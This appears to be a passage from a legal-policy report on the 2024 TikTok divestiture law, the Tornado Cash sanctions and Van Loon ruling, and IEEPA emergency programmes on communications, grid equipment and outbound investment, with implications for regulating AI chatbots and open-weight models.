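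The Act works through the same intermediaries as the 2020 bans. It forbids companies to distribute, maintain or update an app that a foreign adversary controls (Thompson Hine, *President Biden Signs Law That Includes Provisions to Ban TikTok*, 2024). In practice, these companies are app stores and hosting companies. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in *Public Law 118-50* (U.S. Congress, 2024) and gave them 270 days, until 19 January 2025. The president can designate other apps after public notice and a report to Congress.

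An app is exempt from the ban after a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the president determines ends the adversary's control and prevents any continuing operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. A stake of 20 per cent or more held by owners in an adversary country counts as control. The president could extend TikTok's deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

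A company that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for every US user who accessed the app as a result. TikTok claimed 170 million American users by then, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. Challenges to the Act itself had to be filed within 165 days, as Pillsbury noted, and Congress sent all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

That court upheld the Act in December 2024. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the Act a week later in *TikTok v. Garland*, two days before the deadline and without dissent. The Berman Amendment, which had defeated the 2020 bans, played no part because it does not bind Congress, so only the constitutional question remained.

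The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about corporate ownership. It treated the law as content-neutral because the government's justification, the risk that China would collect Americans' data, did not depend on what people said on the app. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and found that the Act met this test. TikTok had proposed to store data under American supervision, but the Court deferred to the government's judgment that it could not reliably police such an arrangement. The speech could also continue if TikTok were sold.

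The government's second justification was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not rely on it, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed that restraint but doubted that the law was content-neutral. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale, its data collection and its exposure to Chinese control.

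Beeler had applied similar First Amendment tests to WeChat in 2020 and reached the opposite conclusion, so the existence of a statute does not fully explain the different results. The government presented the Supreme Court with years of evidence and a history of failed negotiations, while Beeler had a thin record assembled in weeks. The option to sell also answered the objection that the government had ignored obvious alternatives. An emergency order with a better record and a sale option might therefore have survived a First Amendment challenge, but the sale option would not have solved the problem with IEEPA's exemptions.

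### Five orders not to enforce

TikTok stopped working in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Other ByteDance apps also became unavailable, as did Marvel Snap, a card game made by a Californian studio but published by a ByteDance subsidiary. TikTok returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to protect the companies that supported it.

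On his first day as president, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. Four more orders followed.

| Signed | Executive order | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 14166 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 14258 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 14310 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 14350 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 14352 | 23 January 2026 |

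Trump did not make the certification that the Act required for its single extension, and instead cited his constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other suppliers that they had not broken the law and that the Justice Department was giving up its claims against them. Apple and Google restored the app on 13 February 2025. It is doubtful whether a later attorney general would have to honour those letters, and no court has tested them.

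It was hard for anyone else to enforce the ban. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* describes enforcement as the department's responsibility, and Congress gave private parties no right to sue suppliers for breaking the ban. Judges also rarely review a decision not to bring a case. One official's choice therefore left the Act unenforced for a year, even though both houses had passed it by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it without dissent.

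The ownership deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause ran out. A new American joint venture took over US users' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the Act's threshold. It also licenses the algorithm to the venture, which is to retrain it on American data. ByteDance still controls the US advertising and e-commerce businesses. Several members of Congress questioned whether this arrangement satisfies the ban on a continuing operational relationship. But Congress had left that judgment to the president, and Trump had already approved the plan in his September order.

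The statute still seems to have achieved more than the emergency orders. In September 2020 Oracle and Walmart had also agreed in outline to take stakes in TikTok, but that deal faded after the courts removed the threat of a ban. In 2025 the threat remained, because Trump could suspend enforcement but could not repeal the statute. Suppliers had to consider that a later administration might seek penalties of $5,000 a user, and that risk probably created the pressure for a sale. But the episode suggests that a law on frontier AI enforced only by the attorney general would depend on the president's willingness to enforce it nearly as much as an emergency order does. Congress could reduce that dependence by letting states or private parties sue, or by leaving less for the president to determine.

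### Chatbots and the exempt materials

Congress did not change IEEPA's exemptions in 2024. In 2023, a House committee approved a bill to remove sensitive personal data from the Berman Amendment's protection, but it never became law. An emergency order against a chatbot or model service would therefore face the same objections as the 2020 bans, and the strength of those objections would depend on what the service does.

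The case for protection is easiest to make when a service publishes to many people. An app where users post AI-generated videos, images or conversations does much the same thing as TikTok. A service that sends automated news summaries to subscribers resembles a news wire. If a president ordered app stores and hosts to drop either one because of foreign propaganda, he would probably lose under both judges' tests.

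Private chatbot answers are harder to classify because the chatbot writes each one on request for a single person. Treasury sanctions rules do not protect materials "not fully created and in existence" when a transaction takes place. A federal appeals court accepted that rule in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a case about software that a chemical engineer had marketed to Iran. The court held that the president may restrict materials made to one buyer's specifications but not mass-produced ones. Beetlestone found that this distinction did not help the government against TikTok, whose users post for a wide audience, but a chatbot's answer looks much more like custom work.

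Nichols, however, rejected the Treasury rule in December 2020 because it would allow every restriction on services such as marketing, even one aimed at the protected material itself. The appeals court in *Amirnazmi* deferred to the Treasury's reading of the statute, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way. A service that answers questions for millions of people also contributes to the wide exchange of information that Congress wanted to protect, even if no two answers are identical. Ordinary question-answering probably has some protection, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

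The exemption for personal communications gives chatbots less protection. Nichols held that the exemption's exclusion for transfers of value concerns value passing between the participants, not the benefit a platform gains from carrying their messages. TikTok only carried messages between other people, but a chatbot company is arguably one of the participants, so a paid subscription could take the conversation outside the exemption. It is also unclear whether typing to a machine is a personal communication. Messages that people send each other through the service would still qualify.

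Functions that act for the customer look least like the exempt materials. They include AI agents that buy goods, move money or operate a company's computers, as well as custom training of a model on a client's data and the rental of computing power. The president could restrict these functions with less legal risk, provided the order did not also shut down the protected ones. That would be difficult with bans like those of 2020, because a hosting company or app store supports the whole service. Restrictions on payments also carry legal risk. Nichols cited an earlier appeals court ruling that gave an example of unlawful indirect regulation, in which the government allowed imports of Cuban informational materials but required buyers to pay into a frozen account.

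A president's stated reasons could matter as much as the choice of functions. Under Nichols's test, an order meant only to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks might count as an incidental burden on speech, provided officials had not also complained in their records about the model's political answers. Under Beetlestone's test, the same order would fail if it cut off a large flow of protected material.

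The 2024 Act applies to services that have more than a million monthly users and let people see content made by other users, so a Chinese chatbot that offered only private conversations would probably fall outside it. To ban one nationwide, a president would have to use other powers such as IEEPA, and the scope of IEEPA's exemptions is least settled for private conversations.

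## Sanctions on Tornado Cash, a piece of software

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments. The sanctions took effect immediately and lasted 31 months. TikTok and WeChat each had an owner that could sue, comply or sell, but nobody could alter or switch off the central parts of Tornado Cash. An appeals court held that the Treasury could not block those parts because they were not property. A similar question would arise if a president tried to sanction an open-weight AI model.

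### How the mixer worked

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public ledger, or blockchain, that thousands of independent computers maintain. Anyone can see every payment on it and the addresses of the sender and recipient. Addresses don't include names, but someone who links an address to a person can trace that person's other payments. A "mixer" such as Tornado Cash obscures the link between sender and recipient by pooling many people's money.

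Judge Don Willett explained how Tornado Cash works in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the appeals court's opinion on the sanctions. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a pool that accepts only that amount, and receives a secret key. The user later uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Observers can see both payments but cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. This protection depends on how many other people are using the pool, so a pool with a single depositor provides none.

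Each pool is a "smart contract", a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a payment or a key. The developers, who included Roman Storm and two Russians, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and could at first change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that control in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became unchangeable, and nobody could remove them from the blockchain.

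People still controlled other parts of Tornado Cash. For a fee, third parties called relayers paid the network charge on a withdrawal, so the user did not have to fund the new address from a traceable one. A contract that could be changed kept the register of relayers and passed some of their fees to people who had locked up tokens called TORN in order to vote. These voters could decide on new features through a "decentralised autonomous organisation", or DAO, but had no power over the pools.

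### The designation

When it announced the sanctions, the U.S. Treasury (2022) said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash since 2019. It named three thefts, which together accounted for about $559 million of that amount. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group already under sanctions, carried out the largest and laundered over $455 million through the mixer. Another $96 million came from the June 2022 theft from the Harmony Bridge, and at least $7.8 million came from the Nomad theft six days before the announcement. Prosecutors later accused Storm of helping to launder more than $1 billion, so the $7 billion probably includes a lot of lawful money.

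The legal basis was Executive Order 13694, which President Barack Obama issued under IEEPA in 2015 to deal with foreign cyberattacks. It covers anyone who gives material or technological support to such attacks. The Treasury complained that Tornado Cash had failed to impose effective controls against laundering. This complaint could apply only to the parts people still ran, such as the website, because nobody could add controls to the pools.

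The August list named the website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), OFAC had never before designated a software protocol that was not an entity. Three months later the Treasury withdrew the designation and immediately issued a new one with 53 addresses. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) added a second legal basis, an order on North Korea that also draws on a statute specific to that country. OFAC now described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. According to guidance reproduced in WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’*, OFAC had not designated the founders, developers, DAO members or users individually.

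### Removed code and stranded money

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, removed the project's repositories and suspended the accounts of developers who had worked on them. OFAC had not said whether publishing the code was still legal, and GitHub had little reason to risk hosting it. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses.

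The sanctions also affected people with lawful reasons for privacy. Tyler Almeida had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale began using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Users could still technically withdraw their money from the pools, but Americans who did so would break the law. People could even become liable for receiving money sent without their consent, because sanctions law can penalise people who are not at fault.

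OFAC issued guidance on 13 September, five weeks after the designation and days after six users sued. The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code* quotes OFAC as saying that Americans could copy the code, post it online, teach it and print it in textbooks. They still could not use the mixer without a licence. Willkie's *OFAC issues 4 new FAQs to address the Tornado Cash designation* (2022) adds that people who had deposited money before 8 August could apply for a licence to withdraw it, and that OFAC would generally look favourably on such requests. GitHub restored the repositories later in September.

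OFAC allowed people to publish the code but not run it, which largely avoided the free speech problem the government had faced in the encryption cases. The users did raise a First Amendment claim, but they lost it in the district court and did not appeal that ruling.

### What happened to the mixer's use

The most detailed measurements come from Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They collected every deposit and withdrawal in the active ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the weeks before and after the designation.

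| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The TORN token lost about 60 per cent of its market value within days. It had reached a local peak the day before the announcement, which suggests that the sanctions came as a surprise.

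Balances in the pools recovered more than traffic did, growing again after a rush of withdrawals in August 2022. Average balances in the 0.1, 1 and 10 ether pools were higher than before the sanctions, and only the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, stayed lower. This comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the "before" average includes months in 2020 when the pools were new. The mixer could still hide payments, although fewer people were using it.

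Brownworth and colleagues also looked at the companies that process Ethereum payments. "Builders" assemble payments into blocks, and "proposers" choose which block to add to the ledger. A builder can refuse to include payments from a listed address. Few did so at first, and the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash payments rose after September 2022. On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash payments. Among major builders, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, handled nearly all the payments that remained.

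Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the legal clarity the ruling provided. That is plausible, but prosecutors announced charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August, and OFAC sanctioned Semenov the same day (Willkie, *US designates one of the co-founders of Tornado Cash*, 2023). Builders may have been reacting to the prospect of prison as much as to the court's reading of IEEPA. Money does not seem to explain why some builders carried on, since blocks with Tornado Cash payments earned lower fees on average.

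The study has other limits. Blockchain data do not reveal a user's nationality, so the researchers could measure cooperation with the sanctions but not whether Americans, whom the sanctions bound, complied. They also could not tell whether the missing users were criminals or people like Almeida. They had no comparable unsanctioned mixer to use as a control. *Blockchain Censorship*, an earlier study by Anton Wahrstätter and others that they cite, found that the sanctions delayed the mixer's payments by only seconds.

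### Van Loon and the meaning of property

The six users, led by Joseph Van Loon, argued that the Treasury had exceeded its powers under IEEPA. The Treasury had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign person, that the smart contracts were property, and that Tornado Cash had an interest in them.

The Texas district court accepted all three points in August 2023. It gave "heightened deference" to the Treasury's own definition of property. It reasoned that each smart contract was a standing offer to the public, like a vending machine, and therefore a kind of contract. It found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because it profited from the mixing and relaying. In October 2023 a federal court in northern Florida also ruled for the Treasury, in a case brought by the advocacy group Coin Center.

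On 26 November 2024 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the Texas ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judges could no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the panel interpreted "property" itself. Dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed IEEPA, define property as something a person can own, and ownership normally includes the right to exclude others.

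Willett concluded that nobody could own the immutable contracts, because nobody could change them, remove them or stop anyone from using them. He noted that the sanctions had not even prevented the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. Changeable contracts were different, since their developers could disconnect them.

The Treasury also relied on its regulations, which define property with a long list that includes copyrights, royalties, "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". The panel replied that everything on the list is something people can own, and then rejected the specific categories:

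- **Contracts.** A contract needs at least two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with software. A vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or withdraw the offer, but nobody could unplug the pools.
- **Services.** A service involves human effort. The pools were tools that people used in providing a service.
- **Something like a copyright.** The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools as an author profits from a book. But the fees came from the changeable relayer register, and the Treasury had no evidence that any foreigner had locked up TORN to receive them.

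The courts disagreed mainly over what to count as the target. The district court treated the mixer, its relayers and its fees as one business, while the appeals court examined the pools separately. The district court's view is closer to how the service worked, because relayers made the pools much more useful. But IEEPA lets the president block property, and a successful business can depend on things it does not own, such as a public road.

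The panel did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or whether it had an interest in the pools. It also did not rule on the changeable contracts, because the users had based their case on the immutable ones, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) points out. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's reach, but wrote that only Congress could fix a gap in a law older than the modern internet.

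### Delisting and the criminal cases

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, two months after President Donald Trump returned to office. According to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the department cited "novel legal and policy issues" and said it was exercising its discretion. The appeals court had already ordered judgment for the users on the immutable contracts, so the Treasury had little discretion over those. It could have tried to keep the changeable parts on the list but chose not to.

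The U.S. Treasury (2025) then told the district court that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide. A dismissal on that ground would have spared the Treasury a final judgment. The court ruled that the case was not moot because nothing prevented the Treasury from imposing the same sanctions again. In April 2025, it set the designation aside and permanently barred its enforcement.

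The criminal cases against the developers continued because they concern the men's conduct, not whether the code is property. Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev days after the original designation. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an illegal money transmitting business, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, says that count carries up to five years in prison.

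The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry Storm on both, and he could face up to 40 years in prison if convicted. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives a start date of 26 April 2027, although the judge has not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. The sanctions charge concerns the Lazarus Group's use of the mixer, so it survived the delisting of Tornado Cash.

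Tornado Cash's pools are still running. In November 2026, a thief who had stolen $270 million was moving some of it through them (Barrington, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, 2026). The four main pools held about $444 million in early December (CoinLab, *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). By then the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, was urging users to withdraw because today's computers can attack the mixer's cryptography (Abrams, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, 2026). Nobody can repair the pools, for the same reason that nobody could shut them down to comply with the sanctions.

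### Open-weight models

Downloaded copies of an open-weight model resemble the immutable pools because the developer cannot change or recall them. But a pool exists once, on a shared ledger, while each copy of a model sits on a computer whose owner can delete the file or deny others access to it. A court would therefore have less reason to say that nobody can own a given copy. If an American company holds the copy, however, the Treasury must still find a foreign interest in it.

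The developer's copyright might count as property that the Treasury can block. OFAC's list of property includes copyrights, patents and royalties, and Willett accepted that people can own all of them. If a Chinese laboratory charges large commercial users for a licence, it has a contract with two parties and an income from it, both of which the Treasury can block. The argument is weaker when the laboratory gives the model away on terms that let anyone use it for any purpose. The Treasury would then rely on a copyright that the owner has largely agreed not to enforce, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's trained parameters. The Berman Amendment, which played no part in the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, could be a further obstacle.

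A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers is much easier to sanction, because it has bank accounts, customer contracts and computers, and its staff provide a service in the ordinary sense. Blocking that property could cut American customers off from the hosted model and any paid support, but it would not disable copies they had already downloaded.

Sanctions on a released model could also have less practical effect than those on Tornado Cash. The mixer hid each user among the others, so it worked less well as people left, whereas a model works equally well however few people use it. The largest models need expensive hardware, which many users rent from cloud companies, and those companies would probably remove a sanctioned model as quickly as GitHub removed the mixer's code. That would keep the model out of most American businesses, but foreign laboratories with their own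 chips could still run it.

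## Emergency technology programmes that lasted and one that lapsed

Judges stopped the IEEPA measures against TikTok, WeChat and Tornado Cash. Other technology programmes under the act have survived or ended depending on whether the next president wanted them. Between 2019 and 2023, presidents declared emergencies over communications technology, the power grid and American investment in Chinese technology. The communications and investment programmes each survived a change of president and party. The grid programme lapsed after a year, although President Donald Trump had worded its order much like the communications order and aimed it at much the same countries.

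### Communications technology

Trump signed Executive Order 13873 on 15 May 2019. It lets the Commerce Department ban dealings in communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", if the department finds an undue or unacceptable risk. The order named no country or company. Trump used the emergency declared in the order for the TikTok and WeChat bans before Commerce had finished its procedure for reviewing deals.

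Commerce published that procedure on 19 January 2021, Trump's last full day in office, and President Joe Biden let it take effect two months later. It lists the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Officials who open a review consult other agencies and send the companies an initial finding. The companies then have 30 days to dispute it or offer safeguards, whereas TikTok had no comparable chance to respond in 2020. Commerce normally has 180 days from the start of a review to allow the deal, ban it or attach conditions.

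Commerce issued the first ban under the procedure in June 2024, five years after the order. It barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States from 20 July and from updating existing copies from 29 September. Antivirus programs can read almost everything on a computer, and officials feared that the Russian government could force the company to misuse that access. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved customers to another product, UltraAV, which some found on their computers without having knowingly agreed to it. The ban on updates was effective because antivirus software soon loses its value without them. A downloaded AI model keeps working without updates, so a similar ban would achieve much less.

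In January 2025 Commerce used the order against a whole class of products, connected vehicles. Its rule bars passenger cars with certain communications or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030, which gives carmakers time to change suppliers. The rule took effect in March 2025, after Trump returned to office.

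Trump and Biden have both renewed the 2019 emergency, across three presidential terms. *Cabling Installation & Maintenance* reported Biden's renewal in *White House extends ICT supply chain emergency declaration* (2023), and Trump renewed it in the White House's *Notice of May 9, 2025* (2025). The latest renewal, the White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026), is a few sentences long and refers to deals involving "a foreign country or foreign national", where the 2019 order referred to foreign adversaries. The change may reflect diplomacy with China, but it probably has little legal effect, because the notice continues the original emergency without amending the order.

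Biden expanded the same emergency in February 2024 with Executive Order 14117 to cover foreign access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The Justice Department's rule under the order restricts data deals with companies tied to the same six countries when the data cover more than a set number of people, such as 100 for human genomes. The rule took effect in April 2025 under Trump, whose Justice Department kept it but gave companies that were trying to comply another 90 days before full enforcement.

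The data rule also interprets the Berman Amendment's exemption for "informational materials" as covering only expressive works, not technical or functional data. If courts accepted that reading, the exemption would probably not protect an AI model's trained parameters. The judges in the TikTok cases read the amendment more broadly, but videos are much more obviously expressive than parameters.

### American investment in China

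Executive Order 14105, which Biden signed on 9 August 2023, declared a new emergency over American investment in Chinese technology companies. Investors often bring management help and business contacts as well as money, and the order was meant to keep all three from companies that could strengthen China's military or intelligence services. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the Treasury proposed rules in June 2024 and issued the final version that October. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025, nearly 17 months after the order and 18 days before Trump returned to office.

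The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. For AI, they set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. They must notify the Treasury of an investment if the model was trained with more than 10²³. The rules also ban some investments regardless of computing power, including those in systems intended for military use or mass surveillance.

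Training computation turned out to be a poor guide to which Chinese developers mattered. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the figures for its V3 model in December 2024, a week before the rules took effect. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. An investor in DeepSeek would therefore have had to notify the Treasury, but the computing threshold would not have blocked the investment, even though V3 was one of the most capable Chinese models of the time.

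The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That number is small, but it is a poor measure of the programme's effect because investors who dropped a deal had nothing to report. Companies could also try to move outside the programme's scope. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes how the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by the American firm Benchmark Capital in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its legal base to Singapore.

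### From emergency order to statute

Congress had considered investment controls before Biden signed his order. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require notification of some investments, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final defence bill. Congressional leaders dropped another version from a spending bill in December 2024. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. By then the emergency order had been in place for 28 months.

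The statute added a new title to the Defense Production Act. The comparison below takes the countries and the legal basis from the statute, and the details on biotechnology and AI from the Treasury's proposed rule of 22 October 2026.

| | Emergency rules, in force since January 2025 | COINS Act and proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | IEEPA, with yearly renewal of the emergency | Defense Production Act, Title VIII |
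| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Maduro |
| Technologies | Semiconductors, quantum technology, AI | Also supercomputing, hypersonic systems and, under the proposal, biotechnology |
| AI developers | Ban or notification, depending on use and training computation | Proposed ban on investment in developers of any AI system |

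Most importantly, the programme no longer needs a declared emergency. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes this as a large part of the statute's purpose. A president could once have ended the programme by ending the emergency, but repealing the statute would take an act of Congress. However, the statute expires seven years after enactment unless Congress extends it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

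The executive branch also keeps much control over what the programme covers. The Treasury sets the technical limits that determine which investments investors must report and which they may not make. It can add technologies if it consults congressional committees and takes public comment, according to the department's announcement in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). A later administration could narrow the rules through the same process, or enforce them lightly, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

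The statute gave the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new rules for investors, and left the 2025 rules in force until then. The Treasury is taking comments on its proposal until 7 December 2026. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes the former trade official Ryan Majerus, who called the proposal the first step in "a fairly long process".

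The proposed rule would drop the computing thresholds. Rhodium Group attributes this to the speed of AI development, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single number. The rule would instead use the term "super intelligence system", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The term covers almost anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes this as significantly stricter than the current system. A flat ban would not become obsolete as training methods improve, but it would treat a company that makes warehouse robots much like one that trains frontier models.

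The proposal would also apply the rules to more Americans abroad. An American executive at a foreign company would have to personally notify the Treasury of certain deals they knowingly directed, whereas the current rules only require executives to stay out of prohibited deals. Rhodium Group reports concern that this would make American staff a liability to their employers. It also describes the statute as a "forcing function", because the deadline required the administration to revisit a Biden programme while Trump was trying to make deals with Beijing. The result was a proposal for tighter controls, which an emergency order would not have required anyone to write.

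### The grid emergency of 2020

On 1 May 2020 Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system (the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks). Executive Order 13920 gave the Energy Department powers similar to those Commerce had received a year earlier. The department could ban purchases of equipment from foreign adversaries if it found that the purchases posed an undue risk.

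The order gave the department 150 days to write rules, and it missed the deadline. Meanwhile, utilities had to buy transformers and control systems without knowing which suppliers the department would exclude. Power Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security* reported in October 2020 that the department was still reviewing 98 comments from companies and others, and that the uncertainty was "crippling" for procurement. On 15 January 2021 the department still planned to propose a rule that year, according to Morrison Foerster's *About Face?* (2021).

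The department issued only one restriction under the order. On 17 December 2020 it barred utilities that supplied critical defence facilities from acquiring certain Chinese equipment. Mayer Brown's *Another One Bites the Dust* (2021) notes that this covered a narrow set of equipment at a limited number of sites, which the department did not disclose. The ban took effect on 16 January 2021. Four days later Biden took office and suspended the emergency order for 90 days, in an executive order mainly about public health and climate.

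When the suspension ended on 20 April, Trump's order briefly came back into force, as Mondaq's *A Clean Slate for Executive Order 13920* points out. The Energy Department revoked the December ban the same day. In its *Revocation of Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities* (2021), the department agreed that foreign adversaries threatened the grid but said it wanted "a stable policy environment" while it developed a better strategy. It also asked companies how far a future power to ban equipment should extend, according to its *Securing Critical Electric Infrastructure*. Biden let the emergency expire on 1 May 2021 without replacing it.

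### The new grid emergency

Trump declared another grid emergency on 26 August 2026. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), Executive Order 14421, cites the growth of AI and data centres among the reasons a power failure would do more damage than before. Its long list of equipment includes battery storage and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid.

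The order prohibits nothing until the energy secretary makes two findings, although some headlines called it a ban. The first is that the equipment, or a critical part or service connected with it, comes from a company tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity". This term covers countries under a US arms embargo and others that the secretary judges harmful to national security or foreign policy. The second is that the purchase poses an undue or unacceptable risk. A purchase from an allied country could therefore fall under the order if the equipment depends on Chinese software or maintenance.

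The secretary may also order utilities to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment installed before the order. This provision is the most open to legal challenge, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property. A maintenance contract with the manufacturer might count as one, but a transformer that a utility bought outright years ago may have no foreign interest left.

The Energy Department must publish rules by 24 December 2026. In September it asked for comments by about 9 October, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026) suggests that the department may model its rules on Commerce's review system for communications technology.

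Companies have raised objections like those of 2020. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, found support for protecting the grid, but also complaints that the order threatens investment by restricting equipment based on where it comes from instead of what it can do. A later finding could block any purchase a utility has begun since 26 August, so buyers are again signing contracts without knowing the rules.

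### Why some programmes survived

| Executive order | Declared or extended an emergency | First restriction took effect | What the next president of the other party did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13873, communications technology | May 2019 | July 2024 | Renewed the emergency and used the order |
| 13920, power grid | May 2020 | January 2021 | Suspended the order, then let the emergency lapse |
| 14105, investment in China | August 2023 | January 2025 | Kept the rules; Congress then passed a statute |
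| 14117, bulk sensitive data | February 2024 | April 2025 | Let the rules take effect |

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these four programmes was legal, so their differences come from political and administrative choices. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but two of the choices allow fairly close comparisons between programmes.

In May 2021 Biden had to decide whether to renew two emergencies that Trump had declared under the same act, with similar wording and largely against the same adversaries. He let the grid emergency lapse on 1 May, even though his Energy Department accepted that foreign adversaries were targeting the grid, and renewed the communications emergency later that month. So neither a foreign target nor agreement between the parties about the threat was enough to save a programme.

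The comparison from 2025 suggests that the foreign target mattered more. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, which placed reporting duties on American developers. He kept the investment order, even though its proposed rule had used a definition of AI from the revoked order, as Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment* noted. In February 2025 he ordered a review of whether the investment controls were strong enough. Restrictions on Chinese companies had bipartisan support, which supervision of American AI companies lacked.

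Companies that have spent money complying with detailed rules may prefer to keep them, especially if repeal would help competitors who spent nothing. That could protect the connected-vehicle rule as carmakers replace their suppliers. But it explains little about why the programmes have survived changes of president so far. Commerce's procedure was one day old when Biden took office and had not yet bound anyone, and the Treasury's investment rules had been in force for less than three weeks when Trump returned.

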